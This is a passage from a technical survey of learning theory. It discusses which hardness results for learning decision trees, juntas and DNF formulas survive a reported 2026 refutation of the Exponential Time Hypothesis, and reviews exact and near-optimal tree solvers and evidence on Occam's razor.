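Vardi also rules out polynomial-time learners for much smaller trees under a weaker assumption. If LWE takes more than 2^O(n^(2/3)) time, no polynomial-time learner exists even for rules that depend on only about √(log N) × (log log N)² variables. A tree for such a rule has fewer leaves than any fixed power of N. Every junta is also a DNF with short terms, so the results apply to DNF formulas. Vardi believes these are the first results to base the hardness of improperly learning polynomial-size DNF formulas on LWE. It remains open whether trees with only (log N)^c leaves are hard to learn for constant c, and whether any of this hardness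 holds for uniformly distributed inputs.

The lower bounds apply only to learners that see random examples. Servedio describes how membership queries make juntas easy to learn. Given two inputs with different labels, the learner changes one of them in half of the bits where they differ, asks for the new input's label, and keeps the new input and whichever original has a different label. With a million variables, about 20 such queries find a variable that affects the output. Repeating this finds all k relevant variables and learns the junta in time polynomial in N and 2^k, which is polynomial in N when k = log N. Vardi's attack on LWE could not answer those queries, because it doesn't have the secret key.

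## Which assumptions the hardness results rest on

Vardi's bounds for juntas and trees assume that LWE is hard, Pitt and Valiant's result on three-term DNF formulas assumes RP ≠ NP, and several later bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). All three assumptions are unproven. Apart from results about restricted learners, such as statistical query learners, every lower bound on the running time of learning depends on an unproven assumption. Its proof turns a fast learner into a fast algorithm for some other problem, so the bound is only as credible as the assumption that no such algorithm exists. A reader can judge that assumption by asking which algorithm would refute it and how close the best known algorithms come.

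### From P ≠ NP to ETH

Five assumptions about the worst case support most of the results so far. They run from the weakest to the strongest:

1. P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would refute it.
2. RP ≠ NP. A polynomial-time algorithm that flips coins would be enough to refute it.
3. NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithms. Solving 3-SAT on n variables in time n^(log n) would refute it.
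4. No algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. An algorithm with time 2^(n^0.99) would refute it.
5. ETH: for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

A formula with n = 2^20 variables, about a million, has 2^1,048,576 possible assignments. For the same n, n^(log n) is 2^400 and 2^(n^0.9) is 2^262,144. Each assumption implies the ones before it, provided that the last three also exclude randomised algorithms. Results about learning usually assume the versions that do, because learners may be randomised too.

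Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but they support weaker conclusions. For example, P ≠ NP implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in polynomial time, but leaves open how much longer it takes. Proving that a learner needs n^(log n) steps therefore requires a stronger assumption.

### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), times a polynomial in the number of variables and clauses. It also handles clauses of any other fixed length and counts the satisfying assignments. Since log log n/√log n tends to 0, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, so ETH is false. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, establishes a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked that the Lean statement expresses the intended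 result.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another a month later.

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) use a small example to explain one of the algorithms in OpenAI's paper. The formula (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) has five satisfying assignments. To find this number, we can count a true clause as 1 and a false one as 0, multiply the two clauses' values for each of the eight assignments, and add up the products. Counting each clause separately would be faster, but it doesn't work here because the clauses share x2.

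The algorithm therefore replaces x2 in the second clause with (1 − T)x2 + T x3, where T is a number it can vary. The sum becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x3, so the formula splits into two parts with three and one satisfying assignments, and the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so the original sum, at T = 0, is 3 + 2 = 5. For a large formula the sum is a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm reconstructs it from values of T at which the formula nearly splits into small groups.

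The speed-up starts at input sizes that no computer will ever handle. Szeider calculates that the algorithm with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Dias and Lima calculate that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proved running time does not drop below 2^n until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

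### Results that lose their proof

The NP-hardness results, including the one by Koch and colleagues for learners with queries, are unaffected because they rely only on P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP.

Four groups of results assume the randomised ETH. Below, n is the number of variables in a 3-SAT formula, and V is the number of variables the learner sees.

- Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, showed that learning trees of size V takes about V^(log log V) steps, even if the learner may answer with a DNF formula. Bshouty extended this in 2023 to targets without negation.
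- They also showed that a learner that must output a k-junta needs V^Ω(k) steps, so trying every set of k variables is close to the best possible.
- Cavalar and colleagues gave a bound of V^Ω(log V) for monotone formulas.
- Blanc and colleagues proved the sharp form of their trade-off, in which a learner with a small constant times n examples needs exponential time.

Blanc and colleagues also proved a version in which the gap between the number of examples needed with and without a time limit can be arbitrarily large. This version assumed that some problems solvable in nondeterministic time p(n) take 2^Ω(p(n)) steps. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity mentions Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that this assumption is also false, at least for standard Turing machines with several tapes. The new method simulates any such nondeterministic machine in fewer than 2^(cT) steps for every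 c > 0, once its running time T is large enough.

The bounds may still be true even though their proofs no longer hold, and nobody has used the October algorithms to build a faster learner. Proving the bounds now requires a new assumption that the known algorithms do not contradict.

### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Stearns and Hunt proposed a suitable assumption, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), in 1990, nine years before ETH. It states that no algorithm solves SAT for CNF formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues proved in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that SH is equivalent to the fourth assumption in the list above. OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict SH. At n = 2^65536, ignoring constants, the factor log log n/√log n in the exponent of its running time is 1/16, whereas refuting SH with ε = 0.01 would require a factor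 of about 2^(−655).

The equivalence is not obvious, because a 3-SAT formula on n variables can have about n³ clauses. An algorithm that takes 2^(L^0.9) steps might then need 2^(n^2.7), far more than exhaustive search. The proof uses *sparsification*, which splits a formula into two cases when many clauses share a part, such as x1 OR x2. If the shared part is true, all those clauses are satisfied, and if it is false, they all become shorter. For any small δ, repeating this produces 2^O(n^(1−δ)) formulas with O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses each, where C is a constant. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. With C = 2 and δ = 0.04, for example, there are 2^O(n^0.96) formulas with about n^1.08 clauses each. The algorithm would solve them all in 2^O(n^0.972) steps, which would contradict the fourth assumption.

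If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of size s^b, SH rules out algorithms that solve the new problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps on instances of size N. ETH gives the same exponent without the loss of ε. Brunner and colleagues prove that the SH bound also holds for randomised algorithms under a randomised SH, and for reductions that take up to 2^(s^α) steps with α < 1.

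### Which learning bounds return

Under the randomised SH, the bound for monotone formulas falls only slightly, from V^Ω(log V) to V^((log V)^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The reduction produces a learning problem in which log V is about √n. A learner that took V^((log V)^0.9) steps, which is 2^((log V)^1.9), would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.95) steps, and the randomised SH rules that out. The same calculation works for any exponent below 1 in place of 0.9.

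For juntas, the bound holds again when k is at least some fixed power of log V. Here the reduction divides the n variables into k groups and makes one set for each assignment to a group, about 2^(n/k) sets in total. If k = √n, then log V is also about √n, so a learner running in time V^(k^0.9) would again solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.95) steps. For much smaller k, SH gives no useful bound.

The trade-off between examples and time also holds under the randomised SH, in a slightly weaker form. A learner that uses m examples can be turned into an algorithm for SAT that tries all 2^m ways to label them. With n^0.9 examples and 2^(n^0.9) steps for each run, SAT would take roughly 2^(2n^0.9) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. So a learner with n^(1−ε) examples cannot be fast, although a number proportional to n is enough. Under ETH, the lower bound on the number of examples matches this up to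 a constant factor.

SH does not restore the V^(log log V) bound for trees and DNF formulas. The proof of that bound starts from a set cover problem of size about 2^(n/k), in which either k sets are enough or many more are necessary. This gap disappears once k exceeds about log n/log log n. A polynomial-time learner would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n/log n) steps, faster than OpenAI's algorithm but still consistent with SH.

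Xiaoyu Li's October 2026 note, *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?*, proposes a family of finer assumptions that would help. As Brunner and colleagues describe it, each one rules out randomised algorithms that solve SAT in 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps, for some constant c. The October algorithms refute the assumption for c < 1/2 and leave it open for c ≥ 1/2. Assuming it for any c from 1/2 up to but not including 1 would again rule out polynomial-time learners for trees. With c = 1/2, the exponent in the lower bound would be about √(log log V), down from log log V. However, a slight improvement to the known algorithm would refute this assumption, so I would give it less weight than SH.

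Koch and colleagues also derived the optimal bound for trees, V^Ω(log s), from a conjecture that small set covers are hard to approximate. ETH's failure does not directly refute this conjecture. Translating a set cover problem into 3-SAT takes at least one variable per set, so the new algorithm would be much slower than trying all small covers. But Koch and colleagues had cited bounds based on ETH as evidence for the conjecture, and those bounds no longer support it. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) does not rely on ETH. It shows that a fast proper learner for trees would help to solve the nearest codeword problem, which is to find the valid message closest to a corrupted one.

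SH could also fail, for example if someone solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.8) steps. Even then, a polynomial-time learner for monotone formulas would be ruled out as long as 3-SAT takes longer than 2^O(√n) steps, because such a learner would solve 3-SAT in that time. Results that assume NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithms would hold as long as SAT takes at least 2^(L^β) steps for some constant β > 0.

### Average-case and lattice assumptions

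The evidence against improper learners mostly rests on the assumption that random instances of a problem are hard. Assumptions of this kind do not fit into the list above because, although each implies P ≠ NP, nobody knows how to derive any of them from P ≠ NP, SH or even ETH.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz based their hardness result for DNF formulas on the assumption that random k-SAT formulas are hard to refute. This assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so OpenAI's much slower algorithm does not contradict it.

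Vardi lists other assumptions that imply DNF formulas are hard to learn. One is about pseudorandom generators whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits, and another is about noisy linear equations with few variables each. A polynomial-time learner for DNF formulas would refute all of them, along with LWE, so the hardness of learning DNF formulas is more credible than any one of these assumptions.

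LWE has additional support because Regev gave a quantum reduction from worst-case lattice problems to it. If every quantum algorithm for those problems takes exponential time, both versions of Vardi's assumption are true. These versions rule out only attacks that use about n log n samples and distinguish LWE from random numbers with an advantage above 1/10, whereas earlier learning results also assumed that no attack succeeds with far more samples and a far smaller advantage.

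The October algorithms do not make LWE easier. With a secret of n = 1,000 numbers and q = 1,000,000, there are about 2^20,000 possible secrets to try. Vardi's version has about 22,000 samples, each with 1,000 multiplications, so a direct translation into 3-SAT would have more than 22 million variables. In general the translation takes more than n² variables, so an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with N variables in time 2^(N^γ) would break LWE in about 2^(n^(2γ)) steps. Vardi's weaker assumption excludes attacks in time 2^O(n^β) for a single β above 1/2, such as 0.51. To refute it this way, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to run in about 2^(N^0.25) steps, and a much slower algorithm would already refute SH.

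Lattice algorithms are a more direct threat. An efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem would endanger lattice-based encryption. Bernstein (2026) reported in August that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have a computer-checked proof that an algorithm by Simon for this problem takes at least 2^(n/9) steps, so it is exponential too.

The table gives the status of the main results in early December 2026. "Stands" means that nobody has refuted the assumption.

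| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the smallest conjunction, tree or DNF is hard | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Finite automata are hard to approximate within any polynomial factor | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time proper learner for DNF formulas, or for size-s trees with queries (Koch and colleagues) | RP ≠ NP | Stands |
| No fast learner for the SAT class from O(log n) examples (Blanc and colleagues) | RP ≠ NP | Stands |
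| Smallest consistent tree is hard to approximate within 2^((log s)^δ), for any δ < 1 | No quasi-polynomial algorithms for NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time learner that outputs trees of any polynomial size (Alekhnovich and colleagues) | No randomised algorithm for SAT in time 2^(n^λ), λ < 1 | Stands; follows from randomised SH |
| Monotone formulas take V^Ω(log V) (Cavalar and colleagues) | Randomised ETH | Proof lost; V^((log V)^(1−ε)) under randomised SH |
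| Outputting a k-junta takes V^Ω(k) (Koch and colleagues) | Randomised ETH | Proof lost; V^(k^(1−ε)) under randomised SH, if k is at least a fixed power of log V |
| Sharp trade-off between examples and time (Blanc and colleagues) | Randomised ETH | Proof lost; holds up to n^(1−ε) examples under randomised SH |
| Trees and DNF formulas take about V^(log log V) (Koch and colleagues, Bshouty) | Randomised ETH | Proof lost; SH does not restore it, and Li's hypothesis with 1/2 ≤ c < 1 gives a weaker bound |
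| Trees take V^Ω(log s) (Koch and colleagues) | Set cover conjecture | Stands, with less evidence for the conjecture |
| No polynomial-time improper learner for DNF formulas | Random k-SAT is hard to refute | Stands |
| No polynomial-time improper learner for (log V)-juntas or trees with V leaves (Vardi) | LWE takes more than 2^O(n^β) steps for some β > 1/2 | Stands |

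## Computing the exact minimum on real data

Finding the smallest decision tree is NP-hard in the worst case, but several programs now find the best small tree for a real data set and prove that no better one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reported that such programs could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes/no variables in about ten minutes. The best programs now handle 100,000 examples and about 250 variables if the tree has at most four levels of tests.

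### Errors plus a penalty for each leaf

Often no rule fits every example in real data. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) tested their solver, OSDT, on the COMPAS data, which record whether police arrested each of 7,215 people within two years of release. The data have twelve yes/no variables about sex, age and criminal record. Several of these exclude each other, so they allow at most 320 combinations of answers. A tree has to give everyone with the same answers the same label. If 30 people share their answers and police arrested 12 of them, every tree makes at least 12 mistakes in that group.

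OSDT therefore looks for the tree that minimises

(fraction of examples with the wrong output) + λ × (number of leaves),

where the user chooses λ. For the seven examples on five variables, a single leaf that outputs 0 makes one mistake and scores 1/7 + λ. The tree for x1 AND x2 makes no mistakes and scores 3λ. The three-leaf tree wins if λ is below 1/14, and the single leaf wins if λ is larger. For COMPAS, Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.005. A leaf then costs as much as 36 mistakes, so an extra leaf has to correct at least 37 to pay for itself. The best tree at this λ is right about 66.9 per cent of the people.

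Finding the smallest consistent tree is a special case of minimising the sum. Suppose a tree with s leaves fits all m examples and λ is below 1/(sm). One mistake then adds more to the sum than all s leaves together, so any tree that minimises the sum is a smallest consistent tree. The minimisation is therefore NP-hard too.

Other solvers set a hard limit on depth or on the number of tests and minimise the mistakes within it. Both versions let the user trade accuracy for size, unlike the requirement of a perfect fit.

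### How the solvers search

The dynamic programming method for truth tables finds a smallest tree for every subcube. With a sample, the smallest tree at a node depends only on the examples that reach it. In the seven-example sample, the conditions "x1 = 0" and "x1 = 0 and x2 = 1" describe different subcubes, but the same three examples satisfy both. An earlier solver, DL8.5, stores its results by condition, so it would solve the same problem twice. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduces GOSDT, a solver developed from OSDT that stores results by the set of examples and therefore solves the problem once.

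The solvers also use lower bounds to skip most of the search. In the seven-example sample, let λ = 1/70, so that each leaf adds as much to the objective as a tenth of a mistake. Suppose the solver has already searched the trees with x1 at the root. The examples with x1 = 0 need one leaf, and those with x1 = 1 need a test of x2 with two leaves, so the total is equivalent to 0.3 mistakes.

The solver next tries x3 at the root. The four examples with x3 = 0 all have label 0, so one leaf is enough, at a cost of 0.1. The examples with x3 = 1 are 11111, 01111 and 10111, which have both labels. A single leaf makes a mistake and costs 1.1, and any larger tree has at least two leaves and costs at least 0.2. So every tree with x3 at the root costs at least 0.3 and cannot beat the one already found. The solver discards x3 without searching for the best tree on those three examples. The same calculation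 rules out x2, x4 and x5, which completes the proof that three leaves are optimal.

Another bound limits how finely an optimal tree can divide the data. If a group of examples becomes a single leaf with the more common label, at most half of the group is misclassified. Replacing that leaf with a subtree adds at least one leaf, so it can improve the objective only if the group contains at least a fraction 2λ of all examples. For COMPAS at λ = 0.005, an optimal tree never splits a group of fewer than 73 people.

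Hu and colleagues count about 9 × 10^28 trees of depth at most four on 20 variables, so a solver must rule out nearly all of them without examining them individually. In their experiments, two of the bounds each cut the time to reach the optimum by a factor of at least 100. One of these bounds counts the mistakes that no tree can avoid because people with identical answers have different outcomes.

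### From OSDT to SPLIT

Lin and colleagues report that GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of examples but works best with a small or medium number of variables. Numerical data quickly exceed that number because, to keep the optimum exact, a solver needs one yes/no variable for each threshold between neighbouring values, such as "age at most 20". In one credit data set they tested, 23 numerical variables become 1,407 yes/no variables. Using fewer thresholds is faster but can exclude the best tree. In a small example that Lin and colleagues constructed, a common way of reducing the thresholds lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent.

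*MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and Hebrard, 2020) reported running times several orders of magnitude shorter than earlier solvers on data sets with tens of thousands of examples. The solver limits the tree's depth and number of tests, and has a special routine for subtrees of depth two. STreeD, from *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023), extends the method to any objective for which the best subtrees always combine into a best tree. Such objectives can include fairness limits or different penalties for different mistakes.

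van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, measured how long STreeD takes on data generated from random trees. At depth three, it finished within minutes even with a million examples and 300 variables. At depth four, the times were:

| Yes/no variables | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | seconds | seconds | minutes |
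| 150 | seconds | minutes | minutes |
| 200 | seconds | minutes | over two hours |
| 250 | minutes | minutes | over two hours |
| 300 | minutes | over two hours | over two hours |

The time an exact search takes grows in proportion to the number of examples, but much faster with tree depth. With k variables and depth d, the search may face (2k)^d subproblems, so for k = 100 each extra level can multiply the work by 200. Van der Linden and colleagues advise against exact search for trees much deeper than five levels.

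Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, give up the guarantee of an exact optimum to scale further. They found that in near-optimal trees, the tests close to the leaves are mostly the ones a greedy method would choose. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches all combinations of tests only near the root, and scores each combination by completing the tree greedily. It then replaces the greedy subtrees of the best tree with optimal ones. For trees of depth five, it searches the first two levels exhaustively.

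On a bicycle rental data set, with a small penalty on leaves, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, and their trees predicted about equally well. When the penalty was large enough to make the best tree tiny, both took around a second. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead at each node. Its running time per example grows as k²d², and k²d² is 250,000 for k = 100 and d = 5.

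Looking ahead helps when no variable is informative by itself, for example if the label is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ. LicketySPLIT tries each variable at the root and completes the tree greedily. With x1 at the root, the greedy step splits on x2 and the tree makes no mistakes, so LicketySPLIT chooses x1 or x2. If the label is the parity of three variables (whether an odd or even number of them are 1), looking one level ahead is not enough, but SPLIT with two levels of lookahead still finds the tree.

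Several 2026 projects build on this work. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* uses LicketySPLIT to find a set of near-optimal trees, often in less time than the 2025 program takes to run once. *ArborEnum* computes such sets for numerical variables. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* instead reduces the number of variables and examples the solver has to consider.

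### SAT encodings for rule sets

Dynamic programming does not work for DNF formulas, because their terms can overlap. A common alternative is to translate the question "is there a rule of size N that fits?" into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that make the formula true. The October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT does not help, because its advantage appears only on formulas far too large to write down.

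In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) look for *decision sets*, which have rules for both labels. For the seven examples, one such set is "if x1 AND x2 output 1", "if NOT x1 output 0" and "if NOT x2 output 0". Its size is 7, counting one for each literal and one for each rule. Earlier work minimised the number of rules first. Yu and colleagues object that a person would probably understand five rules of 20 conditions more easily than three rules of 100 conditions.

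The encoding writes the rules one after another in N positions, each of which holds a literal or an output. The example above becomes x1, x2, output 1, NOT x1, output 0, NOT x2, output 0. The formula has three kinds of variables:

- one for each position and each of the data's variables, which is true if the position uses that variable
- one for each position, which gives the value that the literal or the output requires
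- one for each example and position, which is true if the example satisfies all the literals so far in the current rule.

Clauses then require every example to reach at least one output and to have the same label as any output it reaches. Of the seven inputs in the example, all match at the first position, the four with x1 = 1 match at the second, and only 11111 matches at the third, where the output is 1.

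The program tries N = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the formula has a solution. It does not use binary search, because too large an N may produce a formula the solver cannot finish solving. It can also find the rules for each label separately, which here means solving two problems of sizes 3 and 4 instead of one of size 7.

The length of the formula grows in proportion to N × m × n, which is 245 for the seven examples and 50 million for 10,000 examples, 100 variables and 50 positions.

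To allow mistakes, Yu and colleagues use *MaxSAT*, in which the solver must satisfy some clauses and maximizes the total weight of the others it satisfies. They give weight to clauses that are satisfied by correct labels and unused positions. *MLIC* (2018) uses MaxSAT to learn an AND of clauses, and obtains a DNF by swapping the labels and negating the result.

Yu and colleagues tested the programs on 1,065 training sets from 71 data sets, which had between 14 and 67,557 examples and up to 384 variables. Each run was limited to 30 minutes. The program that looked for a perfect fit for both labels at once solved only 196 cases. The MaxSAT version with the heaviest penalty on size solved 1,024, and the greedy program RIPPER solved 1,048. This MaxSAT version's rule sets averaged about 4 literals, compared with 35 for RIPPER.

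Much of this success comes from solving an easier problem. In more than 400 cases, the MaxSAT answer was a single literal that gives every example the same label. The MaxSAT approach had lower average test accuracy, at 61 per cent against 68, counting unsolved cases as zero. These experiments show that exact solvers can find very small rule sets on real data, but not that they can find a smallest consistent one for more than a minority of data sets.

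### Which quantities must be small

Parameterised complexity studies why some instances of an NP-hard problem are easy. It measures running time by the input length L and a second quantity p, such as the size of the tree. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in p if some algorithm solves it in f(p) × L^c steps, where c is a constant and f may grow very fast. For L = 10,000 and p = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^p × L steps needs about 10 million, while one that takes L^p steps needs 10^40. For problems that are *W[1]-hard* in p, most researchers believe that the exponent of L must grow with p.

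Ordyniak and Szeider showed in 2021 that finding a smallest consistent tree is fixed-parameter tractable when three quantities are taken together as the parameter: the tree's size, the number of different values each variable takes, and the largest number δ of variables in which two examples differ.

With yes/no variables, any two examples with different labels differ in at most δ variables, and a consistent tree must test at least one of those variables. An algorithm can therefore pick such a pair, try each of these variables in turn, and repeat with a pair that the chosen variables do not separate. For δ = 3 and five tests, this gives at most 3^5 = 243 sets of variables, compared with about 8 × 10^12 possible sets of five among 1,000 variables. The smallest tree may test variables that are not needed to separate the pairs, so an algorithm guaranteed to find it must also try adding some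 variables to each set.

δ is naturally small in some data. If every patient has at most five of 1,000 possible symptoms, any two patients differ in at most ten of them.

The argument fails if the tree may make mistakes, because the tree can then leave a pair together and get one of the two examples wrong. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) studies trees that may disagree with up to t examples, and notes that even a few exceptions can make the best tree much smaller. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge, 2025) proves that if t may be large, the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of tests, even for yes/no variables and δ = 2. The refutation of ETH does not contradict the assumption behind W[1]-hardness, but the paper's more precise time bounds no longer follow, because they assume ETH or its strong version.

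For numerical data, *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (2022) shows that the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of variables, but stays small if one of the two labels appears on only a few leaves.

### Improving a greedy tree step by step

Local search starts with a finished tree and makes small changes to it. Harviainen and colleagues study changes that move the threshold of a test and changes that replace a test with one on another variable. Finding the best k changes of either kind is NP-complete.

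Their algorithm takes time proportional to (D + 1)^(2d) times a polynomial in the input length, where d is the number of variables and D is the number of values each one takes. The examples at any node lie in a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and there are at most (D + 1)^(2d) such boxes. With three variables of ten values each, the bound is about 1.8 million. With ten such variables, it is about 7 × 10^20.

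In their experiments, the best single change to a greedy tree usually removed only a few mistakes. Greedy trees may still be far from the best possible, because neither kind of change alters the shape of the tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a stronger method by Schidler and Szeider, which improves parts of a greedy tree with a SAT solver. According to the survey, the resulting trees are near-optimal, and the method is much faster than solving the whole problem exactly.

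### Optimal and greedy trees compared

Earlier comparisons disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the main reason was the depth limit. Papers proposing optimal methods usually gave the greedy program CART the same limit, while more sceptical papers let CART grow trees without that limit.

Their own comparison uses both versions. It covers 109 public data sets with two labels, 250 to 100,000 examples, and at most 50 variables, no more than eight of them numerical. They replaced each numerical variable with ten thresholds, split each data set into training and test parts in five ways, and chose the size of each tree by cross-validation on the training part. They computed the optimal trees with STreeD.

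With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on the test data, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. On one data set about electricity prices, the two methods were about equally accurate with 10,000 training examples, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred.

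On artificial data from random trees with up to eight leaves, CART and the optimal method both reached 100 per cent accuracy once there were more than 1,000 examples, but CART still used eleven leaves on average, compared with eight for the optimal method. CART limited to the true depth of three stayed at 98 per cent accuracy however much data it received.

Optimal trees were also more robust to wrong labels, but only when cross-validation chose their size. Without that step, they fitted the noise in small samples and did worse than CART at the same depth.

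The gain is therefore mostly a smaller tree. An average improvement of one or two points may not justify a long computation, but a person can check a tree with eight leaves and not one with a hundred. The choice of data sets also favours exact solvers, because it excludes data with many variables, on which they are too slow to use.

### Choosing a method

1. Fit a greedy tree first and choose its size by cross-validation. It takes seconds and gives a score to beat. If size does not matter, stop here.
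2. Require a perfect fit only if the labels are reliable. Otherwise use a penalty per leaf or a limit on size.
3. Convert the data to yes/no variables and count them. If a depth of four is enough, an exact solver is practical for up to about 250 variables with 100,000 examples, or 150 with a million. Choose the penalty or the size limit by cross-validation here too.
4. If there are too many variables, drop the least useful ones or use fewer thresholds. The solver's proof of optimality then applies only to the reduced data.
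5. If the tree has to be deeper or the variables have to stay, use a method with limited lookahead such as SPLIT or LicketySPLIT.
6. If an exact solver has to stop early, use one that reports a lower bound. Suppose the greedy tree scores 0.160 and the solver has proved that no tree scores below 0.155. At λ = 0.005, the best possible improvement is then worth a single leaf. Keep the greedy tree as a fallback, because *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) warns that an interrupted dynamic programming search can return a worse one. The search may also have found the best tree long before it can prove it. On the COMPAS data with twelve variables, OSDT found the optimum after about 5 per cent of its running time and spent the rest on the proof.

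## Whether smaller rules predict better in practice

Van der Linden and colleagues found that, on the data they tested, optimal trees were about as accurate as greedy trees five times their size. Many people who build decision trees believe the stronger claim that a small rule predicts better because it is small.

The Occam bound concerns a short list of rules that the learner fixes before seeing the data. If a rule on the list fits many random examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. The bound does not support the stronger belief that, of two plausible classifiers that label every training example identically, the simpler one will usually be more accurate on other cases. Webb called this belief the *Occam thesis* in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996).

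The bound gives only an upper limit on the error. With 5,000 random examples and 99 per cent confidence, that limit is 2.9 per cent for a consistent rule of 200 bits and 27.8 per cent for one of 2,000 bits. The longer rule may still be the target itself and have no error.

Logic alone cannot show that smaller rules predict better. Webb cites a theorem by Schaffer that no preference among rules does better than any other when averaged over all possible learning tasks. If every function that fits a sample were equally likely to be the target, every consistent rule would on average be right on half of the unseen inputs. A preference for small rules can therefore help only if real targets tend to be short in the learner's notation. Webb thinks that real tasks differ from random ones, because people choose variables that they expect to be related to the label. Experiments are needed to find out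 whether this favours small rules.

### Every tree that fits twenty examples

In *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), Murphy and Pazzani used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that fits a sample, except trees with useless tests, which send all the training examples the same way. Their main target was (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x5), which needs a tree with eight tests. In each trial, they trained on 20 of the 32 possible inputs and tested on the other 12.

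Over 100 trials, trees with five tests were on average more accurate than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. From seven tests to sixteen, the error rose steadily with size. Murphy and Pazzani then ran 1,000 trials and worked out which size was most likely to give the most accurate tree, depending on the size of the smallest one that fitted:

| Tests in the smallest consistent tree | Size most likely to be most accurate | Trials |
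|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 5 | 317 |
| 6 or 7 | 8 | 282 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | same as the smallest | 401 |

In 599 of the 1,000 trials, the best choice was larger than the smallest tree. When the smallest tree had six tests, a random consistent tree with eight tests was more accurate with probability 0.56 and less accurate with probability 0.23. In 999 trials the smallest tree had fewer than eight tests, so it mislabeled at least one unseen input.

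Knowing the correct size would not have been enough to identify the correct tree. On average, 377 trees with eight tests fitted the 20 examples, but only about 18 of them classified all the other examples correctly. When the smallest consistent tree had five tests, trees of that size predicted better than trees with eight.

The same experiments contain evidence for small trees. When two random consistent trees differed in size, the smaller was more often the more accurate, and its advantage usually grew with the difference in size. Choosing the smallest tree also worked better than always choosing one larger by a fixed number of tests. The smallest trees were the most accurate when the target was a single variable or an AND of two variables. On real data about shuttle landings, the error rose with tree size throughout.

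According to Webb, Murphy later found that the result depends on the target. A preference for small or complex trees did well when a tree of the preferred kind described the target best. Murphy and Pazzani still advise a learner that knows nothing about the target to prefer small rules, because too many large trees fit the sample to choose among them without further knowledge. In their trials, an average of about 5,000 trees with 13 tests fitted the sample.

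Twenty examples are far too few for the Occam bound to give a useful guarantee. A tree with eight tests takes about 50 bits to write down (17 for its shape, 24 for the variables and 9 for the leaf labels), while the sample has only 20 labels. Murphy and Pazzani also tried 31 training examples, but then the result is partly guaranteed in advance. A tree with fewer than eight tests cannot compute the target, so if it fits 31 of the 32 inputs, it must be wrong on the last.

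In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* (2007), Esmeir and Markovitch sampled consistent trees for many real data sets, which have too many such trees to list. Smaller trees tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant on most of the data sets. This agrees with Murphy and Pazzani's comparison of random pairs. However, a correlation over all sizes doesn't show that the smallest tree is the most accurate.

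### Adding tests that change no training label

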